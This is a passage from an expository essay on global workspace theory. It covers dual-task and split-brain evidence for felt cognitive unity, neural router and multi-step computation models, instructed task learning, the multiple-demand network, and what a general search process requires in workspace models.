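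Each group of people experienced only one order, so differences between the groups might have contributed, although this is unlikely because three experiments were compared with three others. People filled in the timeline after the trial, and the memory of a sound can last for several seconds, so a defender of the workspace could reply that they became aware of the tone late and then worked out from this memory when it had really occurred. That would save the hypothesis of delayed awareness, but it would also mean that people's reports of when things happened don't show when those things entered the workspace.

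### Whether an unnoticed wait produces continuity

Suppose the walking woman is choosing between two trains when her sister asks over the phone whether she is tired. Her answer comes a third of a second late. If awareness has to wait for the channel, the question seems to her to arrive just as she settles on a train. She doesn't experience the question waiting, so one thought appears to follow another without a gap. The channel would both cause the delay and prevent her from noticing it, and her impression of a single reasoner moving smoothly between topics would come from the architecture.

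This would support the idea that people's reports about their thinking draw only on what the workspace has carried. It would also mean that the feeling of unity does not reflect how long anything waited. An architectural correlate of the feeling has to vary with it, but the delay can change by several hundred milliseconds without people reporting any difference. The correlate would have to be the existence of a serial channel, since how much the channel carries makes no difference to the reports.

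Bratzke and Bryce found that people judged the length of whole trials fairly well. Their estimates correlated with the true total at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.24 for their estimates of the time they took to answer the second stimulus. People therefore know roughly how long everything took, but they attribute some of the time to the wrong part of the trial rather than leaving a gap. Experience can still seem continuous when events in it are misplaced.

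If memory is responsible instead, the smoothness comes from how people reconstruct the last second or two, and changing the order of a sound and a picture can disrupt it. The bottleneck was present in both orders, yet the reports changed, and a correlate should change with the reports. If the difficulty explanation is right, we can learn little about consciousness from the estimates.

None of these researchers asked people whether they felt like a single reasoner. Someone who notices that her answer was late may still feel that the same person chose the train and answered the question. Researchers could check by asking people, after trials in both orders, whether they had turned from one task to the other or had been doing both. If people who notice the delay feel just as unified as people who miss it, failing to notice the delay is not what makes thinking seem unified. That conclusion looks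 quite likely at present, because people often know they have to put one thing off while they finish another.

### Dividing the broadcast

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. After the operation, researchers can therefore show something to one hemisphere and see what the other does.

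*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic result in which a patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He says he saw "dog", but his left hand draws a fire. Neither his speech nor his drawing ever combines the words into a hot dog. This is what should happen if one broadcast normally brings speech, action and memory into agreement, but can't cross between the hemispheres in this patient.

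de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, note that global neuronal workspace theory is not very explicit about these patients. It seems to imply that they have two conscious agents, since each hemisphere has its own prefrontal areas from which to broadcast. Yet the patients behave normally in company and report feeling unchanged after the operation. *Hemispheric disparity theory* presents the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: each person has one mind, which one integrated brain produces; the operation produces two separate streams of experience; and the patients' experience is largely unified.

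The puzzle is less serious for felt cognitive unity than it seems. According to the argument from broadcast to unity, a system describes itself using the contents its own workspace carries, so two workspaces should produce two descriptions, each of a single thinker. This gives no reason to expect anyone to feel like two people. When a patient says that he feels the same as before, the words come from his left hemisphere, which would produce the same report whether or not the right hemisphere had become a second thinker.

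One of Bekir's patients, TJ, shows how this could work. When the researchers put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand when she used it to answer. When she failed to copy simple patterns of coloured blocks with her right hand, she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly completed most of the patterns with her left hand. She could explain her failure without supposing there was another thinker, as one would expect if her speech had no access to information in her right hemisphere.

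### Pinto's single agent

Yair Pinto and his colleagues drew a different conclusion from two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto, Neville and colleagues confirmed that the patients could not compare things shown on opposite sides of the visual field. But they knew when something had appeared on either side, and they could respond with either hand or in words, whereas older accounts held that only the left hand could respond to something on the left. In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), Pinto, de Haan and Lamme called the patients "a single conscious agent with split perception."

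Some evidence separates what patients perceive from how they respond. de Haan and colleagues report that one patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and named them better when they appeared on the right. Which hand he used or whether he spoke made no difference. If each hemisphere controlled its own responses, his right hand should have done badly with pictures on the left. *Visual integration across fixation*, a later study from Pinto's group, found that a patient no longer combined information from the two sides automatically but could still do so deliberately. The patient did not notice that the automatic combination had failed.

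At least three explanations of such results do not require a single agent, and de Haan and colleagues stress that these explanations are compatible with one another. Their review is a useful guide because its twelve authors include people from both sides of the dispute, among them Pinto and the neuroscientist Lukas Volz.

1. Pathways below the cortex survive the operation, and some of them carry visual information between the hemispheres. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, receives signals from both sides of the visual field and sends signals to both hemispheres.
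2. Each hemisphere has some control over the upper part of the arm on its own side, so the right hemisphere may be able to guide a right-handed response. Researchers don't yet know whether it can do so alone.
3. The hemispheres may signal to each other through the body, for example with tiny movements of the eyes or face. Volz and Michael Gazzaniga, one of the pioneers of split-brain research, favour this explanation, which they call cross-cueing.

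In a well-known demonstration, a digit appeared on the left of a patient named Joe. He guessed it aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until the guess was right. Three up-or-down signals can distinguish eight possibilities, so this kind of cueing can work well when a patient has to choose among a few known answers, as in many experiments. Picking out one of 1,024 pictures would take ten signals, so Pinto's case would be much stronger if patients still did well with very many alternatives and very little time. De Haan and colleagues offer another interpretation of Joe's game, suggesting that he may have known the digit all along but had trouble saying it.

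Another difficulty is that Pinto tested his patients decades after their surgery. Discover reports that his team accepted that the hemispheres might have found new ways to exchange information in that time. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) announced his plan to look for the same results in more split-brain patients, whose numbers are falling quickly.

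### One centimetre of fibres

A newer group of patients offers a better comparison because one of them, BT, kept a small part of his corpus callosum. His surgeons left about a centimetre of the splenium, the rearmost part, to avoid complications. These fibres mainly join visual areas, so Bekir and colleagues expected him to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands. They compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. In the touch test, the experimenter touched a spot on one of a blindfolded patient's hands, and the patient indicated that spot with the same hand or showed the matching spot on the other.

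| Patient | Months since surgery | Touch located with the same hand | Touch located with the other hand | Objects in the left hand named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (1 cm left) | 70 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR (complete cut) | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ (complete cut) | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ (complete cut) | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

BT did well on every test. The others did well when one hemisphere could handle the whole task and usually failed when information had to cross. Some tests had very few trials, partly because the researchers stopped tests that were frustrating the patients. But TJ's 4 out of 30 is hard to attribute to chance, since she made no mistakes with the same hand. NR also performed spoken commands with his left hand and copied block patterns with both hands, so a complete cut did not have the same effects in everyone.

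Bekir and colleagues take this as evidence against Pinto's claim that control of responses stays unified. They also doubt that pathways below the cortex are enough, because all four patients still had them and only BT showed no disconnection. Both points count against the strong view that any patient with a complete cut will respond as one agent, but neither shows that Pinto was wrong about his own patients, who had had decades to adapt. The two research groups also used different tests, and knowing that something has appeared requires much less information to cross between the hemispheres than knowing how many fingers someone is holding up.

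Brain scans of the new patients gave similar results. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured which regions became active together. After a complete cut, the usual links between the hemispheres broke down across many networks. In patients with some fibres left, these links remained widespread, even in a patient with only a centimetre of fibres. Volz, who worked on the scans, had expected a partial cut to damage only the networks that relied on the missing fibres.

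This result is encouraging for the idea of a workspace that carries one content at a time, because such a workspace wouldn't need a wide connection between the hemispheres. BT's surgeons cut the front of the corpus callosum, which carries the fibres between the two prefrontal cortices. If he has a single workspace, its prefrontal parts must therefore communicate by an indirect route, perhaps through areas at the back of the brain. A narrow route may be enough only after years of adjustment. Other patients with little more than the splenium left had trouble with some kinds of information when researchers tested them two to six months after surgery, whereas BT had had about six years to adjust.

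The scans do not show that the brain broadcasts one item at a time, because regions can be active together for other reasons. They also do not show what it is like to be BT. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, used a headline saying that a few fibres can "unify consciousness", but the researchers measured how well information crossed between the hemispheres and how closely activity in the two matched. A shared broadcast would need both, but these findings are compatible with several accounts of why the broadcast feels like anything.

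### Two workspaces, or one with poor inputs

If a complete cut leaves two workspaces, each hemisphere should select and broadcast its own contents. If it leaves one workspace with poor inputs, the patient is still a single reasoner but receives information that the brain has failed to combine. De Haan and colleagues compare this second possibility to watching a film with the sound and picture out of sync. Subcortical links and outward cues could either keep two workspaces coordinated or supply information to a single one.

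Split-brain patients' failure to compare things across the visual field is hard to explain with a single workspace. In one experiment, patients could identify letters on either side with either hand, but mostly could not say whether a letter on the left matched one on the right. On Bayne and Chalmers's definition, access unity has failed, because each letter is available but the two together are not. A workspace should make it possible to compare contents from different specialists. A single workspace could still fail to do so if each letter arrived in too poor a form to compare, or if one faded before the other entered, but its defenders would have to explain why healthy people make the same comparison easily.

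Tests of the bottleneck have had mixed results. Two workspaces should be able to make two decisions at once, and de Haan and colleagues cite work by Hazeltine, Weinstein and Ivry on parallel response selection after the operation. Patients also seem able to search the two sides of a display independently. But other studies suggest that the attentional blink still crosses between the hemispheres, so that processing something on one side makes patients miss something on the other. The P300 was also smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once, which suggests some interaction, though the P300 is a disputed marker of conscious access.

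The two hemispheres could share an attentional blink without sharing a workspace. Structures below the cortex could limit both hemispheres to one selection at a time without carrying the selected content across, so the specialist processors in each hemisphere would receive different contents. Felt cognitive unity is proposed to require both selection and wide availability, and these patients may be the best opportunity to study one without the other.

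de Haan and colleagues propose a test that would avoid most outward cues. A patient would silently choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something specific to it, while a scanner read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers would agree about one time in four. Ten agreements in a row would then be a coincidence of about one in a million, since 4 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,048,576. Habits could still produce some agreement, because both hemispheres belong to someone with one history and might like the same options, so disagreement would be more informative. It would show that a patient can make two decisions at once, which a single workspace should not allow.

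The same review allows for answers between one agent and two. Two agents might share some experiences and decisions but not others, which resembles the partial unity that Hurley took seriously. A workspace could be partly divided if a few contents, such as the location of a flash, reached every specialist while most stayed on one side.

These findings don't yet show whether the right hemisphere has an impression of being a single reasoner. It can recognise a photograph of the patient's face and, in some patients, follow quite complicated instructions, so researchers might be able to ask it. If broadcast and self-monitoring are enough for the feeling, a right hemisphere with both should have it. If the feeling depends heavily on language, as Dennett's account suggests, it might be weak or absent there. The right hemisphere would have to answer with the left hand, but the left hemisphere may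 also be able to move the left arm, so researchers might not know which hemisphere had answered.

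## How the workspace takes on a new task

Dual-task experiments and studies of split-brain patients mainly address whether there is one reasoner. The other half of felt cognitive unity is the impression that this reasoner can turn to any problem, which depends on how a brain with a limited set of specialists does something new. If a researcher tells a person to press a key on the left whenever they hear a high tone, they can do so straight away, although their brain has no specialist for that task. According to global workspace theory, the workspace makes this possible by connecting existing specialists in a new way.

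### A router made of simulated neurons

A router is a network that connects chosen inputs to chosen responses according to the current task. Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, simulated one within a network of about 21,000 neurons and 46 million connections. Sensory neurons form two hierarchies, one for each sense, in which later layers respond to more complex features. Response neurons trigger key presses. Router neurons lie between the sensory and response neurons, and each router population links one stimulus to one response. Task-setting neurons represent the current instruction and excite only the router populations it requires.

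Suppose a participant is told to press left for a high tone and right for a low tone, and a high tone sounds. For simplicity, assume that the tone and the instruction each supply one unit of excitation, and that a router population needs two units to trigger a response. The researcher then reverses the instruction and plays the same tone again.

| Router population | Excitation under the first instruction | Excitation after the reversal |
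|---|---|---|
| High tone → left key | 2 | 1 |
| High tone → right key | 1 | 2 |
| Low tone → left key | 0 | 1 |
| Low tone → right key | 1 | 0 |

The tone prompts a left-key press under the first instruction and a right-key press after the reversal. Only the task-setting activity has changed, not the connections between neurons, so the network needs no retraining.

In the simulation, excitation from the task-setting neurons lets a router population accumulate sensory evidence until it reaches a threshold. Without this excitation, the population accumulates a little evidence but stops short of the threshold. When the researchers cut the connections that switch on the task-setting neurons, the sensory neurons still responded strongly to the stimulus, but the network did not respond. After a normal response, the response neurons inhibit the sensory, router and task-setting neurons that led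 to it, which stops the network from pressing the same key repeatedly.

Zylberberg and colleagues did not simulate a reversal, although their design allows for one. Their network had one task-setting population for each sense, and each population in the top sensory layer fed only one router population. The network could therefore switch the tone task on or off, but not swap the keys. It also could not understand instructions, because the researchers had wired in the rules. They were studying why a flexible system would have trouble with two tasks at once, not flexibility itself.

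### Why a flexible router makes tasks wait

In the model, the task-setting neurons for different tasks inhibit each other, so only one task can be set at a time. If a picture appears 100 milliseconds after a tone, it passes through the sensory layers at the usual speed, but its router neurons get no help from the task-setting neurons until the network has responded to the tone. Meanwhile, the top sensory layer keeps the picture in a local memory.

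This arrangement reproduced the psychological refractory period in detail. When the researchers added a sensory layer to simulate a stimulus that takes longer to read, or made a stimulus more ambiguous, response times changed in the same pattern as they did when people compared numbers with 45.

The same network produced an attentional blink when the researchers masked the second stimulus. It responded correctly to that stimulus in 49 per cent of trials when the gap was 50 milliseconds, and in 90 per cent when the gap was 500 milliseconds. At the shorter gap, it failed to respond in 47 per cent of trials. It missed the stimulus when the local memory faded before the router was free. Making the first stimulus 10 per cent stronger raised correct responses to the second from 49 to 76 per cent, because the network finished the first task sooner. People also miss fewer second stimuli when the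 first is easier to see. The simulation therefore supports the idea that the blink and the delay have a common cause, although it doesn't reproduce every feature of the blink. For example, people often catch a second target that comes immediately after the first.

The researchers built the queue into the network by making the task-setting neurons compete, so the network doesn't show that flexibility requires a queue. They offer two reasons why a brain might work this way, the first being that tasks can conflict. If the word "red" appears in green ink, a person can read the word or name the colour, and the two tasks call for different answers. Tones and pictures with separate responses don't conflict like this, but the brain may queue every pair of tasks as a safeguard.

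The other reason comes from a limit of the model that Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledge. They gave each stimulus-response pair its own router population of 80 neurons and simulated only a few tasks. Pairing each of 50 stimuli with each of 10 responses would take 500 populations, or 40,000 neurons, nearly twice as many as the whole network contained. They conclude that a realistic router would have to represent each mapping as a pattern of activity across neurons that many mappings share.

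Shared neurons make it risky to run two tasks together. Suppose the tone task uses neurons 1 and 2, the picture task uses 3 and 4, and a third task uses 1 and 3. Setting the tone and picture tasks together switches on all four neurons, including the pair used by the third task. Setting one task at a time avoids this confusion. Feng, Musslick and Cohen's group make a similar argument about shared representations, but here the sharing is within one router rather than in many separate places.

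If this explanation is right, both halves of felt cognitive unity could come from the router's shared neurons, which would let it take on a very large number of tasks, but only one at a time. Zylberberg and colleagues illustrated the idea but did not simulate such a router.

### From one operation to a sequence

Planning a trip takes many steps, and later steps have to use the results of earlier ones. *The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) outlines how the brain might chain single operations into a mental program. The title refers to the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. In *Putting neurons in culture*, a lecture on the same idea, Dehaene quotes Turing's comparison between a person doing a calculation and a machine that reads symbols from a tape. The machine has a finite number of internal states and is "directly aware" of only one symbol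 at a time.

In the brain version, the basic step is a *production*, an operation that the brain carries out when certain conditions hold. Many sensory and memory neurons supply evidence in parallel, and groups of neurons accumulate support for different productions. The winning production changes the contents of perception or memory, which then become the evidence for the next competition.

The next table shows how this could work for someone who sees the digit 4 and has to add two, then say whether the result is larger or smaller than five.

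| Cycle | Contents of memory | Production that wins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, nothing added yet | Add two | 6 |
| 2 | 6, addition done | Compare with five | "Larger" |
| 3 | "Larger" | Select the response for "larger" | Key press |

If the instruction were changed to "subtract two, then compare", a different production would win in the first cycle, but the comparison would stay the same. The system could therefore perform many sequences with a few operations.

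Each cycle ends in a definite choice, which matters more as the sequence gets longer. Dehaene cites the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that early errors in a long calculation grow as later steps build on them. If the addition passed on "somewhere around 6.3", the next step would start from that error, whereas a competition with one winner passes on "6". *From a single decision to a multi-step algorithm* (Dehaene and Sigman, 2012) similarly explains the slow, effortful way people work out 23 × 74 as a chain of decisions, each passing its result to the next.

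How long one step takes depends on what counts as a step. In ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thinking, a production (the model's basic step) takes about 50 milliseconds, while the delay between two tasks is closer to 300. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest in their paper on the router that setting up and routing one task may involve several productions. An apparently single central decision in a dual-task experiment may therefore be a short sequence of steps.

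### How well people chain operations

Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, tested the addition-and-comparison task in four experiments. People worked roughly in sequence, but the comparison seemed to start before the addition or subtraction had finished. It also began with the number shown instead of the result. Someone who saw a 4 and had to add 2 would first compare 4 with 5, which favours "smaller", and only later compare 6 with 5, which gives the correct answer.

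The experiments also tested whether chaining needs consciousness. Researchers flashed a digit and masked it so that people did not consciously see it. When they had to guess, people could still name the digit, do the arithmetic or make the comparison better than chance, but they could not chain two operations. The most informative digits were those, such as 4, for which a person who skipped the addition and compared the original digit would get the wrong answer.

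This supports the claim that specialists can carry out single operations unconsciously but need the workspace to pass a result from one to another. Alternatively, a masked digit may leave a weak trace that is enough for one operation but not for two. A workspace theorist could accept this explanation, since on this theory ignition strengthens and prolongs a content. But then the workspace would be needed to keep the content strong, and specialists might pass it along by themselves.

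Passing on a result also takes time. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) compared pairs of tasks in which the second depended on the first with independent pairs. In two experiments, dependence slowed people by more than the ordinary dual-task delay and made their response times more variable. Waiting for a free channel therefore cannot explain all of the delay in chained tasks. Dehaene says researchers know very little about how the brain "pipes" one result into the next operation.

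Some linked decisions may not form a chain. *Serial, parallel and hierarchical decision making in primates* discusses monkeys that made decisions at two levels. Their behaviour showed that they did not finish the first decision before collecting evidence for the second. They may have handled the two levels in parallel because they were well trained, or because evidence for both was available from the start. In the arithmetic task, by contrast, people must do the addition before they have the number they need for the comparison.

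Simulations show that a workspace can support several chains of operations. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) describes a system that connects specialists through a workspace of simulated neurons and performs three tasks made of different chains. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) applies a related design to simplified arithmetic and a block-rearranging puzzle. An artificial network can also learn the order of operations through training, as in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025).

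### Getting a new task right on the first try

People can follow a far wider range of instructions than any of these simulations can. *Rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Laurent and Stocco, 2012) reviews experiments on how people perform a task for the first time after hearing or reading instructions. First attempts are hard to study because a task is new only once, so researchers give people many different tasks and pool the first trials.

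In one experiment, Cole and his colleagues made 64 tasks from 12 rules, with each task combining a logical relation, a question about a word and a finger to press with. The instruction "same", "sweet", "left index" meant that people should press with the left index finger if the answer to "Is it sweet?" was the same for both words that followed. "Grape" and "apple" called for the left index finger, because both are sweet. People were right about 90 per cent of the time on the first trial of a new combination.

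Macaques needed about 20 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy on a simpler task, in which they had to move their eyes in a particular direction for each picture. They also needed months of training in the general procedure, which people learn in minutes. More recently, *Neurons in the monkey frontopolar cortex encode learning stage and goal* reported much faster learning in two trained monkeys, which chose at chance on the first trial of a new problem and were right 89 and 85 per cent of the time on the second. But they still had to learn the answer from the first trial, whereas people in Cole's experiment could be right before receiving any feedback.

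A bonobo named Kanzi came closer to what people do. He understood dozens of English words and correctly followed 74 per cent of requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles", about as well as a child of two and a half. People can also follow instructions without words, as when they assemble furniture from diagrams, but language is the most powerful means of instruction because it can specify an abstract rule directly. Someone who had to discover the rule "lift the red items" by trial and error might first think it applied only to clothes.

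Cole and colleagues attribute this flexibility to *compositionality*, the ability to reuse the same representations in many combinations. A hundred concepts can form 4,950 pairs or 161,700 groups of three, so the number of possible tasks grows much faster than the number of parts the brain has to store. A router with shared neurons would need this property.

There is some evidence that the prefrontal cortex contains something like the model's task-setting neurons. *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* (Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues, 2019) found that when people followed arbitrary rules such as "for coffee, press red button", the lower side of the prefrontal cortex showed activity patterns specific to individual rules from the first time they applied them. People with damage to the side of the prefrontal cortex can sometimes understand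 and remember an instruction without being able to carry it out, so this region seems to help turn a remembered rule into action.

Once set, a rule can trigger its response like a reflex. *The task novelty paradox* points out that new instructions can trigger responses even in situations where the instructions don't apply. *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions)* found that a working memory load affected how people performed newly instructed tasks but not these automatic effects. In terms of the router, performing a new task properly seems to draw on a limited resource, while some of the links the task sets up can respond to a stimulus without using much of it.

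People also seem to need to know what a task involves before they can prepare for it. In *It's Hard to Prepare for Task Novelty*, Chai, Palenciano and colleagues (2025) told people in advance whether the next task would be new or practised. Across four experiments, this warning did not improve their performance. That would make sense if taking on a new task consists mainly of assembling its rules, since the warning doesn't tell people what those rules are.

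### The multiple-demand network

The frontal and parietal areas where Yue, Newton and Marois found a queue belong to the multiple-demand network, which the neuroscientist John Duncan has linked to the control of mental programs. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes the network's main regions, which include parts of the side and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, the anterior insula and a groove in the parietal lobe. Activity in these regions increases as people receive more task instructions. In the corresponding monkey brain areas, neurons change what they respond to, to match the information each step of a task requires.

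Studies of brain damage can provide evidence about whether this network is necessary for solving new problems, which brain scans cannot show. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010), Woolgar, Parr and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage to limited parts of the cortex. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems for which past learning is little help. Damage to each of the proposed frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not.

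Some of these regions lie next to language areas, so damage to those areas might have caused the loss. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues used brain scans of healthy people to map both systems, and measured how far each patient's damage extended into them. They estimated what each patient would have scored on two puzzle tests before the injury and compared those estimates with the actual scores.

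| Damage within | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand network | −0.304 | 0.171 (not significant) |
| Language system | 0.043 (not significant) | −0.275 |

A negative correlation means that patients with more damage did worse. Verbal fluency was the number of words people could produce from a given first letter, adjusted for fluid intelligence. The two columns show opposite patterns, so the amount of brain damage alone is unlikely to explain the results. The effect is modest. A correlation of −0.304 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation between patients (0.304 squared), and the rest came from other sources, including errors in estimating their abilities before the injury.

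Other lesion evidence points to a smaller set of areas. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* examines the same kind of puzzle-solving. Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified* reports that the study, which had a large sample, implicated mainly right frontal regions, with a weak contribution from the right parietal lobe. If that is correct, much of the multiple-demand network may be active during difficult problems without being equally necessary for solving them.

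The multiple-demand network overlaps considerably with the proposed workspace, since both involve prefrontal and parietal cortex. But this is weak evidence that they are the same system, because neighbouring language areas lie in the same lobes and form a separate system. Researchers find the multiple-demand network by comparing hard tasks with easy ones, whereas evidence for the workspace comes from comparing stimuli that people notice with stimuli they miss. Noticing a face without effort should involve the workspace but may demand little of the multiple-demand network.

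The workspace is also supposed to extend beyond the multiple-demand network, into temporal areas. The network may therefore be the part of the workspace that sets up and controls tasks, or it may be a separate system that uses what the workspace broadcasts. The first possibility would fit Sergent and colleagues' suggestion that merely noticing a sound involves a looser sharing of information, which becomes a workspace when the listener has a task to do.

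### Changing the rule and changing the goal

People can change how they respond to a stimulus and which sequence of operations they carry out, often after a single instruction. The router and human Turing machine models explain how a workspace could do both without rewiring. This makes the mapping and the sequence retargetable, but general-purpose search also has to find the plan, as A* finds a new route when only the destination changes. A researcher who changes the instruction from "press left" to "press right" has already supplied the plan.

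Cole and colleagues describe learning a task as a search through the space of possible tasks, and instructions as a way to specify the right one directly. In their example, one of four actions goes with one of four stimuli, so a learner might need up to 16 trials to find the right pair without instructions, but only one with them. People's high accuracy on their first attempts therefore shows how well they can carry out a plan that someone else has found.

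People search for a rule when nobody tells them what it is. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* found that humans and rats both work out rules by testing one hypothesis after another. Learning this way is closer to search than instructed learning is. Prefrontal activity in both species carried traces of the rules they were considering, but these traces could reflect hypotheses generated elsewhere in the brain. The experiment also changed the rule while keeping the general aim of making correct choices.

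Fluid intelligence tests come closer still, because people have to find the answers themselves. The brain damage that lowers their scores might impair the search for a solution, or it might impair their ability to keep following the puzzle's rules while they search. The second explanation is plausible because patients with major frontal damage sometimes break rules they understand. Dehaene suggests that the workspace helps people invent new uses for existing specialists. In the router model, though, the researchers chose every combination of stimulus and response, and the network only had to carry it out.

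## What a general search process needs and which workspace models have it

The router only carries out mappings that researchers or instructions supply. Other models related to global workspace theory have to find part of a plan themselves, so we can ask which of their components finds it. The definition of general-purpose search gives little help because it covers only the input, a goal, and the output, a plan. According to johnswentworth, an observer evaluates a plan's consequences to tell whether a search process works, but the process itself need not evaluate them. To locate the search inside a model, we need a test that also covers how the model produces the plan.

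### A test with five parts

A general search process needs:

1. a goal that someone can change without altering anything else
2. a source of candidates, which can be whole plans or single steps
3. an evaluation of the candidates against the goal
4. a record of what the process has already tried
5. a wide range of goals that it can accept

The definition directly requires a changeable goal and a wide range. The requirement to have candidates and evaluate them comes from Oliver Sourbut's narrower use of "search", which excludes methods that go straight to an answer.

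In practice, a search process needs a record of what it has tried. Suppose someone has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. If she guesses at random and forgets her failures, she will need three guesses on average. If she remembers which rules have failed, she will need two. With 100 possible rules, the averages are 100 and about 50. In a plan with several steps, she also has to remember which earlier position to return to if a step fails.

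The route-finding algorithm A* has everything on the list except the wide range.

A workspace does not automatically have any of the five. Dehaene's (2026) summary of Baars's workspace includes no goal, no alternatives and no standard of success. Suppose the woman planning her weekend has the content "keep it under £100" in her workspace. Every specialist receives it, but it works as a goal only if some process compares prices with it. Broadcast can also make the Saturday train available to every specialist, but some process has to generate that option first. Competition selects content by its strength rather than its usefulness for the goal.

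A workspace that handles one thing at a time increases the need for a record of earlier options but does not provide one. When the Friday train enters the workspace, the Saturday train leaves it, so something else has to retain the fact that Saturday was too expensive. Broadcast may help a search handle a range of goals because it reaches many specialists, but the range still depends on what those specialists can propose and judge.

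### Trial and error in the workspace

The original simulation of the global neuronal workspace is also the model that gives the workspace the largest part in finding a solution. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) simulated the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour. People have much more practice at reading words than at naming ink colours, so the researchers gave the network stronger connections from words to spoken names than from ink colours to spoken names. The network could read the words aloud without using its workspace.

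After 20 trials, the researchers switched without warning to rewarding the network for naming the ink. At first it kept reading the words, so every answer was wrong. Each error raised vigilance, a signal that makes workspace neurons more active, and halved the strength of the connections between workspace neurons that had been active together. The current pattern of activity then tended to collapse, and a partly random new one replaced it. Since every pattern strengthens some specialists and suppresses others, each new pattern amounted to a guess about the rule.

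Dehaene and colleagues call the next 30 or so trials a "search phase". By the end, the network had settled on a pattern that amplified the ink colour and suppressed the word. When they repeated the simulation with different starting connections, the network always found such a pattern, after about 5 to 50 trials.

In this model, the workspace supplies the candidates, and the weakened connections serve as a short-lived record. A connection that has fallen to 50 per cent of its full strength regains a fifth of the remaining loss on each later trial without another such error, rising to 60, 68 and then 74 per cent. An error moves vigilance halfway to its maximum, for example from 0.2 to 0.6, but it takes about ten correct answers in a row to bring it back down.

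The goal and the evaluation are outside the network. Nothing in it represents the instruction "name the ink". It receives +1 after a correct answer and −1 after a wrong one, and the researchers decide which answers are correct. They can set a new goal by rewarding different answers, but the network will adapt only after making a series of real mistakes. If the woman planned her trip this way, she would have to keep boarding trains until one took her somewhere she liked.

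The candidates were also limited, because the researchers scattered the workspace's connections in random patches that ensured a suitable pattern was available from the start. Reward only had to stabilise it. They acknowledge that they had not worked out how much initial variety a network would need to learn many tasks. Their broader theory allows for evaluation before acting, since it connects the workspace to specialist circuits that predict how good or bad a content will turn out to be, but the simulation relied on external rewards.

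The workspace's involvement was also temporary. With practice, the direct connections from ink colours to names grew stronger and those from words to names grew weaker, until the specialists could do the task alone and workspace activity disappeared. That fits the observation that the feeling of effort fades as a task becomes routine. But the workspace had stayed active well after the search ended, because the network still needed it to hold the rule in place, so effort in this model is not a reliable sign of searching.

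### Planning moves before making them

Dehaene and Changeux had already built a network that could evaluate its own plans. In 1997 they simulated the Tower of London, a puzzle in which a person moves three coloured beads between rods of unequal length to match a target arrangement. People with prefrontal damage often find it hard. *Hierarchical neuronal modeling of cognitive functions* describes how the network plans its moves.

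The network receives the starting arrangement and the target. Its evaluation system identifies which beads are free to move, which are in the wrong place and which could go straight to their final position. If a bead can go straight there, the network moves it. Otherwise, "plan units" generate tentative moves, with some random variation. A plan unit activates a series of operations, and each operation activates two gestures, one pointing to a bead and the other to its new position. All this happens internally, before the network commits to a solution.

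To evaluate a tentative move, the network adds up the activity of the units that represent unmet goals. Suppose two beads are in the wrong place. If a move puts one of them right, the total falls from two to one. This triggers an internal reward, and the network stores the new arrangement in working memory. If the total rises, the network rejects the move and returns to an arrangement it stored earlier. This measure can be misleading because a correctly placed bead sometimes has to move out of the way, which raises the total even though the move is necessary.

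In simulations, the network's error rates and solution times closely matched those of healthy people. It solved problems of one, two or three direct moves without trial and error, and used tentative moves for harder ones. When the researchers damaged the plan units or the reward units, the network had trouble only with complex problems, where it moved aimlessly from one arrangement to another. The reward damage shows what happens when a process generates candidates but can't detect whether they bring it closer to the goal. Changeux and Dehaene compare the result to the planning difficulties of people with Parkinson's disease, which reduces the supply of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals.

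This network has a changeable goal, a source of candidates, a way to evaluate them and a record. It lacks only a wide range of possible goals. In the usual version of the puzzle, the rods hold up to one, two and three beads, which allows 36 arrangements. The network can therefore have at most 36 goals, all of them bead arrangements, and could not take on a goal such as finding a cheap weekend away.

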